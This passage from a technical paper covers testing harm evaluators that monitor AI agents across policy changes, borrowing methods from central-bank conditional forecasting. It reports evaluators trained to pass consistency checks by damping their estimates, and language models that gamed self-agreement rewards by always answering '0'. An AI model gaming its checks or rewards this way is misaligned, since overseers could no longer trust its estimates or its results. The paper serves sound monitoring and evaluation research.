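The excuse also has testable consequences. If the agent had kept the first policy in the table, its harm probability with four steps left would have been 0.84, so the policy change must account for a fall of 0.74. By the total-variation bound, the chance of sending must have changed by at least 0.19 at some step, and developers can look for a change that large by running both versions from saved states. Outcomes can also refute the excuse, because only 2.7% of runs would reach the deadline with the file unsent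 if the agent acted on each policy in the table for one step.

The ordinary consistency check still applies to any period when an independent record shows that the policy stayed the same. The record has to cover the model version, the prompt and the tools. An analyst who infers the policy from the harm estimates is assuming that those estimates are correct.

### Training an evaluator to be consistent

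Developers could also train the evaluator until it passes. Suppose an agent is at MILD with five steps left, and a policy change lowers the correct estimate from 0.454 to 0.290 before the agent acts. The training loss is the squared error of both estimates plus $w$ times the squared revision between them. It is lowest when the two estimates differ by

$$\frac{0.164}{1 + 2w}.$$

With $w = 1$, the evaluator learns to report 0.399 and then 0.345, a drop one third the size of the real one. With a very large $w$, it reports 0.372 both times. The evaluator has learned to change its estimates less, so the check finds a smaller discrepancy even though both estimates have become less accurate.

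This penalty does damage even if the policy never changes, because genuine new information also causes revisions. Jia and Zhou (2021), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, prove that as the time steps shrink, minimising squared revisions minimises how much the estimates move rather than their error. They quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, which describes the result as "something more like temporal smoothing than accurate prediction". In their simplest example, the task is to predict the value at time 1 of a quantity that starts at zero and wanders at random. The best prediction at any time $t$ is the current value $x$. They allowed predictions of the form $[\theta(1-t)+1]\,x$, which are correct when $\theta = 0$, but training settled on $\theta = -3/2$. This cuts the total squared movement from 1 to 0.25, but gives the prediction the wrong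 sign for the first third of the time.

*Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to systems that jump between regimes, whose jumps add to the squared revisions. The paper holds the policy fixed, but a policy change is much like a jump to another regime to an evaluator.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning mostly avoids the problem because it adjusts only the earlier estimate and treats the later one as a fixed target. Jia and Zhou show that methods of this type set weighted averages of the revisions to zero, as the martingale property requires. A step that spans a policy change can still give these methods a wrong target. At MILD with five steps left, the targets from such steps would average 0.340, which is too low for an agent that keeps the old policy and too high for one that already follows the new one.

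Consistency can be a useful training signal when the process stays the same. In *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024) predict the time until an event such as a patient's death, assuming fixed transition probabilities. They train each prediction to agree with later ones and compute the targets with a delayed copy of the network. Their method outperformed other methods on datasets with long sequences, and using a delayed copy consistently helped.

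#### Scores that need no outcomes

Martingale scores appeal to developers because the scores can be calculated without knowing outcomes. He et al. propose testing their score further by training models on it. If training lowered both the score and the forecasting error, that would be evidence that the score measures something useful. Related experiments give reasons for caution.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted a language model's forecasts to satisfy one or two rules of probability. The adjusted forecasts broke those rules less, but did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a measure of consistency could learn to game it. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes three of their ten checks.

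*From Drift to Coherence* had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and trained its early answer probabilities to match its later ones. Drift fell sharply and accuracy held up, but the effect on calibration was uneven. With one sample answer in the prompt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.246 to 0.123 on one benchmark and rose from 0.125 to 0.194 on another, compared with asking the original model directly. With five sample answers, the gap fell on both benchmarks.

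The clearest cases of gaming come from rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself. Developers sample several answers to a problem and reward the most common one, so they need no answer key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the performance of a model trained this way improved briefly and then collapsed to near zero. The model had learned to give "0" as its final answer so that its answers would match, even where its reasoning was correct.

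*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that prolonged training led to failures in every model it tested except one specialised in mathematics. One of the failing models got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. The specialised model stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own certainty. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) advises checking any gains on several models.

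Such training does not always fail. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why majority votes can sometimes replace verified answers. It checks whether the errors across a batch of problems share a component, since unrelated errors tend to cancel. A policy change seems likely to produce shared errors, because a safer policy moves many harm estimates in the same direction, and a penalty on revisions would then bias them all the same way.

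These experiments mostly rewarded agreement between separate answers, and none of them trained a harm evaluator. For a harm evaluator, the equivalent of always answering "0" would be giving the same estimate every time. Developers can make this less likely by also training on outcomes, and they can detect it by checking estimates against outcome data kept out of training.

### A failed check as an alarm

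One could reply that a failed check is useful even if it doesn't identify the cause, because someone can then investigate whether the evaluator, the policy or the data is responsible. Akke and colleagues ruled out one possible cause, noise in the belief readings, which can make even a rational agent appear to over-react. They corrected the standard tests for this noise and still found over-reaction in the language models they tested.

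The reply works only if policy changes are uncommon. Suppose a sound evaluator fails 5% of checks under a fixed policy and every check that spans a policy change, while a faulty evaluator fails 80% of both kinds. If one check in ten spans a change, the sound evaluator fails 14.5% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds of a fault by about 5.5. If every check spans a change, the sound evaluator always fails, and a failure slightly lowers the odds of a fault. Investigators also need an independent record of the policy, because without one they could blame any failure on a policy change. Finally, the developers must not have trained the evaluator to pass the checks.

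Even then, the reply addresses only false alarms. If nobody informs the evaluator of a policy change, it passes the check at the moment of the change, so no alarm prompts anyone to look. Developers therefore need to re-examine the evaluator whenever they know the policy has changed, whatever the check's result.

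## Tests that allow for a changing policy

Central banks have faced a similar problem for decades. Their staff often don't want to predict their own committee's interest-rate decisions, so they forecast inflation and economic growth under an assumed path for interest rates, such as no change from today's level. The assumed path corresponds to the named policy in a fixed-policy estimate. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, showed how to test such forecasts when the bank itself does not expect the assumed path to come true.

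### Forecasts that assume an interest rate

Let $y_{t+h}$ be inflation $h$ quarters after quarter $t$, and let $y^c_{t,t+h}$ be the forecast of it that the staff made in quarter $t$ using the assumed path. A forecast is *efficient* if nothing the forecasters knew at the time predicts its error. The plain test fits the regression

$$y^c_{t,t+h} - y_{t+h} = \gamma' x_t + \varepsilon_{t,t+h},$$

where $x_t$ contains things known in quarter $t$, such as a constant and the forecast itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the error that nobody could foresee. If the forecasts are efficient, every coefficient in $\gamma$ is zero. The tests of harm estimates work the same way, since they also use weights known in advance.

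Suppose the staff assume unchanged interest rates when everyone expects a rise of one percentage point, and such a rise would lower inflation by 0.3 points. A perfect forecast for unchanged rates will exceed actual inflation by 0.3 points on average, so the plain test will reject it. If the staff tend to underestimate inflation under unchanged rates by 0.3 points, their faulty forecast will match actual inflation on average and pass the test.

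Faust and Wright add terms for the gap between the assumed and the expected path:

$$y^c_{t,t+h} - y_{t+h} = \gamma' x_t + \sum_{j=0}^{h} \beta_{h,j}\big(i^c_{t,t+h-j} - i^u_{t,t+h-j}\big) + \varepsilon_{t,t+h}.$$

Here $i^c$ is the assumed interest rate, $i^u$ is the rate the bank expected, and each $\beta$ measures how much a gap between them in one quarter shifts the forecast. In the example the gap is −1 and $\beta$ is −0.3, so the added term is +0.3. The constant is then zero for the perfect forecast and −0.3 for the faulty one.

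Central banks rarely publish the interest rate path they expect, so one version of the test infers it from futures prices, which depend on later rates. This requires the bank and traders to expect the same rates, an assumption Faust and Wright consider too strong. In their data, futures predicted rates efficiently for one or two quarters at most.

The other version replaces the expected rate with the rate that followed. An ordinary regression would then give the wrong $\beta$, because an unexpected shock can raise both inflation and interest rates. Faust and Wright therefore use *instrumental variables*, which are known at the time of the forecast and help predict the gap. They then test whether these variables predict the forecast error by more than their effect through the gap. The test needs more instruments than $\beta$ terms, because otherwise the regression can fit the instruments perfectly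 and leave nothing to test.

They applied the tests to 85 Federal Reserve forecasts from 1988 to 1999 and 22 Bank of England forecasts from 1998 to 2003. The table gives some of the p-values from the version that uses futures. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against efficiency.

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, growth: plain test | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
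| Federal Reserve, growth: with added terms | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Bank of England, growth: plain test | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Bank of England, growth: with added terms | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Federal Reserve, inflation: plain test | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Federal Reserve, inflation: with added terms | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

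(The first pair of rows uses a constant and the forecast as the known variables. The other two pairs use a set that a statistical criterion selected.)

The correction strengthened the evidence against the growth forecasts, because the added terms explain part of the error and so leave less noise to obscure a fault. It weakened the evidence against the inflation forecasts in the table, which the test rejected at every horizon before the correction and at only one after it. Ignoring the assumed path can therefore cause both false rejections and false passes, as Faust and Wright conclude. They also found that the known variables explained much less of the error after the correction, so the faults may be small in practice.

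When Faust and Wright dropped the assumption that futures reveal the bank's expectations, little evidence remained against the Federal Reserve's forecasts and none against the Bank of England's. The clearest evidence against the Federal Reserve's concerned growth in the current and next quarter, and it depended on assuming that a higher interest-rate path doesn't raise the growth forecast. The instruments were weak because the gaps in successive quarters were so similar that the data could barely separate their effects. The forecasts may have been inefficient in ways the test couldn't detect, or the bank may have expected different rates from the traders. In the published version of the paper (2008), Faust and Wright warn that faults can go undetected for longer when banks publish forecasts based on an assumed path than when they publish what they expect.

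### Later work on conditional forecasts

Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, avoid the problem of an unknown interest-rate path by testing the forecasting model instead of the published forecasts. They give the model the interest rates that followed, so none of the remaining error comes from a wrong assumption about rates. They stress that a model can forecast well without an assumed path and still respond wrongly when given one. An evaluator could likewise be accurate for the current agent but wrong about how a new version would behave.

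The Bank of England uses the realised paths of its forecast assumptions to explain individual errors. Taylor's speech *Central reservations* describes how Bank staff broke down the error for late 2022 in a forecast made in August 2021. They ran the differences between the assumed and actual paths of interest rates, exchange rates, energy prices and fiscal policy through the models that had produced the forecast. This method requires keeping the old models. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) also separates the effects of these assumptions from those of revised data and new shocks.

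Another approach looks at how forecasts change when the assumed interest rates change. *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019) tests for *absorption*, which means that revising the interest-rate path also revises the rest of the forecast, and *fidelity*, which means that revisions to the path don't predict later forecast errors. The paper finds absorption and mostly finds fidelity in Federal Reserve and private forecasts from 1984 to 2011. But after actual interest-rate decisions, the Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and unemployment hardly moved, while private forecasters revised theirs more. Berge and his coauthors call this peculiar, because Federal Reserve staff assumed for much of the period that rates would stay at their current level. A harm evaluator that doesn't respond to a new version of the agent would show the same pattern.

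Forecasters can also keep an old assumption while revising the forecast. *Conditional macroeconomic survey forecasts* (Glas and Heinisch, 2023) reports that forecasters update their interest-rate expectations less often than their macroeconomic forecasts.

The assumed path may matter less than the theory suggests. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, compared forecasts that the central banks of the United Kingdom and Brazil published simultaneously under two interest-rate assumptions. The forecasts hardly differed in accuracy, and the paper concludes that the choice of assumption has little practical importance.

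That conclusion does not carry over easily to harm estimates, because accuracy is a poor measure of errors in small probabilities. If the true harm probability is 0.001, an estimate of 0.001 has a mean squared error of 0.000999, and an estimate of 0.002 has one of 0.001000. The two estimates are almost equally accurate by this measure, although the second is twice the true probability.

Several economists recommend publishing the expected policy. Faust and Leeper, in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, argue that forecasts based on an assumed interest-rate path make it very hard to infer a bank's expectations, and recommend that banks publish their own interest-rate forecast first. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends that banks unwilling to disclose an expected path let their models predict interest rates rather than use a doubtful assumption. The equivalent for an agent is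 to publish an anticipating estimate along with the probabilities it uses for future versions.

### Where an agent's policy differs from an interest rate

An analyst can write a similar regression for the revisions of harm estimates:

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = \gamma' x_t + \text{policy part} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

An interest rate is a single number, so the gap between two interest-rate paths has a size and a sign in each quarter. A policy gives a probability to every action in every context, and the total-variation distance reduces the difference between two policies to one unsigned number. Halving the chance of a direct violation from MILD moves 0.065 of probability away from harm, but a change that moved 0.065 towards harm would give the same distance.

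The effects also may not be linear. Faust and Wright assume that a gap twice as large shifts the forecast twice as far, which is reasonable for modest changes in interest rates. But if the agent with the confidential file goes from never sending it to sending it with probability 0.07 at each of five steps, the probability of harm rises by 0.30. Raising the probability per step by another 0.07 adds only 0.23.

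The effect of the same policy change also varies between states. With four steps left, the safer policy lowers the harm probability by 0.155 at MILD and by 0.069 at SAFE, but does not change it at ELEVATED. A regression with one coefficient for "new version installed" would mix these effects, and the estimated coefficient would depend on how many runs were at each level.

A release calendar known in advance could in principle serve as an instrumental variable. It predicts which policy the agent will follow, and if the evaluator is coherent, it should predict revisions only through the part due to policy changes. But a single calendar provides only one instrument, which is enough to estimate one average effect but not to test the evaluator's coherence as well.

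Unlike economists, analysts of agents can often get the evaluator's harm estimates for the same state under two policies, and they can run both versions of the agent from that state. They can therefore measure the policy part instead of inferring it from a regression.

### Recording the version

All of these methods need a record of what each estimate assumed. For every estimate, developers should log:

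- the agent's model, prompt, tools and settings
- the evaluator's version
- the deadline
- the policy assumed until the deadline, or the probabilities given to several policies
- any warning or stop that the estimate triggered

Zhao and colleagues also recommend recording how the model is served, because processing requests in batches can change its output.

*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes in the assumptions behind the Bank of England's forecasts. Before August 2004, the Bank's main forecasts assumed a constant interest rate, and afterwards they used market expectations. In 2019, it replaced market expectations for oil and gas prices with the latest price, and in 2022 it went back to market expectations. Anyone who pooled these forecasts without the dates would be combining forecasts based on different assumptions.

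The record can also be wrong about what an estimate assumes. Faust and Wright mention an oddity others had noticed in the Bank of England's constant-rate forecasts. The forecasts tended to show inflation returning to target within two years, which implied that the bank would never need to change rates, yet it changed them frequently. A harm estimate can be mislabelled in the same way. An estimate that supposedly assumes the current version should change when the developers install a new one. If it changes when they announce the new version, it is an anticipating estimate.

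### Scoring the same state under both policies

Suppose an agent at MILD takes one step under the old policy and is still at MILD when the developers install the safer one. The analyst needs three harm estimates: 0.454 before the step under the old policy, 0.393 after the step under the old policy, and 0.239 after the step under the new policy. The difference between the first two is the news part, and the difference between the last two is the policy part. The evaluator must be able to estimate harm under either policy, for example because the developers have fitted a version of it to each. If the estimates come from a language model and vary between readings, the analyst should average several. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per reading, 20 readings under each policy give the difference between the two averages a standard error of 0.016.

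The ordinary consistency check then applies to the news parts. Removing the policy part from each run also reduces noise, as the added terms did for Faust and Wright. At MILD with five steps left, the standard deviation of the revisions falls from 0.255 to 0.216. An analyst would need about 147 runs to detect a bias of 0.05 with 80% power at the 5% significance level, compared with about 205 if they subtracted only the average policy part from every revision.

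This check does not test the estimate for the new policy. Subtracting the policy part from the revision cancels that estimate, so the result would be the same if the evaluator had reported 0.9 instead of 0.239. Testing the new-policy estimate requires either later estimates and outcomes under the new policy, or reruns.

Following Clark and McCracken's method, one could go back to the start of each run and score it under the policy adopted later. This can mislead if the developers chose that policy because of something in the run. In the earlier example, a warning sign appears in a quarter of runs and raises the harm probability from 0.04 to 0.10, while in the other runs the probability falls to 0.02. Suppose the developers install a policy that halves the risk, but only in the runs with a warning sign.

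If every run received the new policy after the first step, the harm probability at the start would be 0.02. The runs that did receive it have a harm probability of 0.05, because they were the dangerous ones. A correct estimate of 0.02 would therefore look far too low. Scoring the state at the moment of the change avoids this problem, because the state then includes the warning sign.

### Testing within one version

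An analyst whose evaluator can't score two policies can still test the steps between policy changes. A step qualifies if the estimates before and after it both assume the policy version the agent used to choose its action. For a correct evaluator, the changes in the estimate over these steps average to zero, so the analyst can pool steps from several versions. Calculating the statistics for each version also helps, because an evaluator whose estimates are too high for one version and too low for the next could pass the pooled test.

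The analyst has to end each series at the policy change and keep everything before it. Discarding whole runs because their policy changed later would bias the test. In the example with the warning sign, it would leave only the runs in which the estimate fell from 0.04 to 0.02, so the average revision would be −0.02 even though the evaluator was correct. Keeping the step to 0.10 and ending the series there makes the average revision zero. A stopping rule preserves the martingale property as long as it uses only information available at the time.

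A test within one version of the policy can detect a stale evaluator. Detecting the drift of −0.039 at MILD with five steps left, with 80% power, takes about 130 steps from that state. A constant error can be detected only once the outcome is known, so at least some series have to continue to the deadline.

### A tolerance for policy changes

If nobody can score the old policy any more, the total-variation bound limits how much of a revision the policy change could explain. Developers can estimate the total-variation distance by giving both versions recorded contexts and comparing their next-action probabilities, without carrying out any action. If the average revision is larger than the bound plus sampling error, something other than the policy change must have caused at least part of it.

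In the five-level example, the bound is 0.26, and sampling error with 400 runs raises the tolerance to about 0.285. The true average revision is −0.114, so an evaluator could exaggerate the fall by another 0.17 and stay within the tolerance. Using the average distance along recorded runs of the old policy lowers the bound to 0.13 and the possible exaggeration to about 0.04.

The same tolerance applies to excess movement because its weight never exceeds 1 in absolute value. For the slope, the analyst has to divide the bound by the standard deviation of the earlier estimates. If that standard deviation is 0.05, even a bound of 0.02 allows a slope of up to 0.4 in either direction, which is more than most real faults would produce.

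Passing this test is weak evidence that an evaluator is sound, because the bound is often too wide for rare harms.

### Running both policies from saved states

The most direct test is to save the state at the policy change, run each policy from it to the deadline, and count the harms. If the harm probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each policy is about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

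The factor 7.85 gives 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

| Harm probabilities | Runs per policy, independent | Pairs of runs, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.393 and 0.239 | 138 | 43 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 196 | 71 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2,320 | 780 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 23,500 | 7,840 |

The last column shows how much developers could save by giving both policies the same random numbers, so that the runs differ only where the policies do. These figures hold if every run that ends in harm under the safer policy would also end in harm under the other. Pairing runs this way works well when the change is a new rule that blocks some actions, but it helps much less when the model is replaced, because the two runs will usually diverge at once.

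Developers can also stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Zhao and colleagues derive a minimum for the average number of reruns that any such procedure needs. By their formula, if a policy's true harm probability is 0.239, showing that it is below 0.393 takes at least 36 reruns on average, with the same power and a one-sided 5% test. If the true probability is 0.001 and the test must show that it is below 0.002, the minimum is about 6,200, so tests for rare harms still need thousands of reruns on average, even with early stopping.

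Starting runs closer to the harm reduces the number needed much further. Suppose harm happens only after the agent reads some credentials, and that it reads them in 1% of runs. If the two policies' overall harm probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, their probabilities after reading the credentials are 0.20 and 0.10. Developers who start from states saved at that point need about 196 runs per policy to detect the difference, instead of 23,500. If the policies don't read the credentials equally often, the developers also have to measure how often each one does.

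To estimate an average over many situations, running each policy once from each of 138 saved states is better than running it repeatedly from a few. Repeated runs are useful when the analyst wants the harm probability in one particular state.

A saved state has to include everything that affects the agent. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a second agent took over a workspace from a first. Starting the second agent in a clean workspace gave a harm probability of 0.178, while starting it from the saved workspace gave 0.118 to 0.119, which is closer to the live result of 0.115.

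Small errors in restoring a state matter when harms are rare. If the restored runs differ from live ones by a total-variation distance of $\gamma$, the estimated harm probability can be wrong by up to $\gamma$. An error of 0.001 could hide the difference between harm probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, and more runs would not reduce this error.

### Choosing the next test

Tests within one version need only existing records, while rescoring states requires evaluator calls and rerunning policies requires many agent runs. It therefore makes sense to start with the existing records and rerun policies only for questions that the other tests leave unanswered.

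| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates jump at a logged policy change, with no drift before or after | The evaluator is following a real change | Run both policies from saved states to check the size of the jump |
| No jump at a logged policy change, then steady drift | Stale estimates | Score saved states with an evaluator fitted to the new policy |
| Drift begins when the log shows no change | An unrecorded change in the agent or its tasks | Compare the mix of tasks, then run the current agent from older saved states |
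| Drift within every version, including the oldest | A biased evaluator, or one that ignores useful information | Check whether the task type or earlier steps predict the revisions |
| Drift only after warnings | The warnings are changing the agent's behaviour | Run the agent without warnings in a simulation |
| Estimates jump when developers retrain only the evaluator | A change in the evaluator's errors | Score the same states with both evaluator versions and compare them with outcomes |
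| Drift only on runs recorded under another policy | The data do not match the policy being assessed | Repeat the check with importance weights |
| The average revision at a policy change exceeds the tolerance | An evaluator error, at least in part | Separate the news part from the policy part, then test each version |
| Anticipating estimates all move the same way after one release | The release decision was a surprise | Check the predicted release probabilities over many decisions |
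| Estimates hardly change until the outcome | The evaluator may be ignoring the run | Compare estimates with outcomes among runs of the same task |
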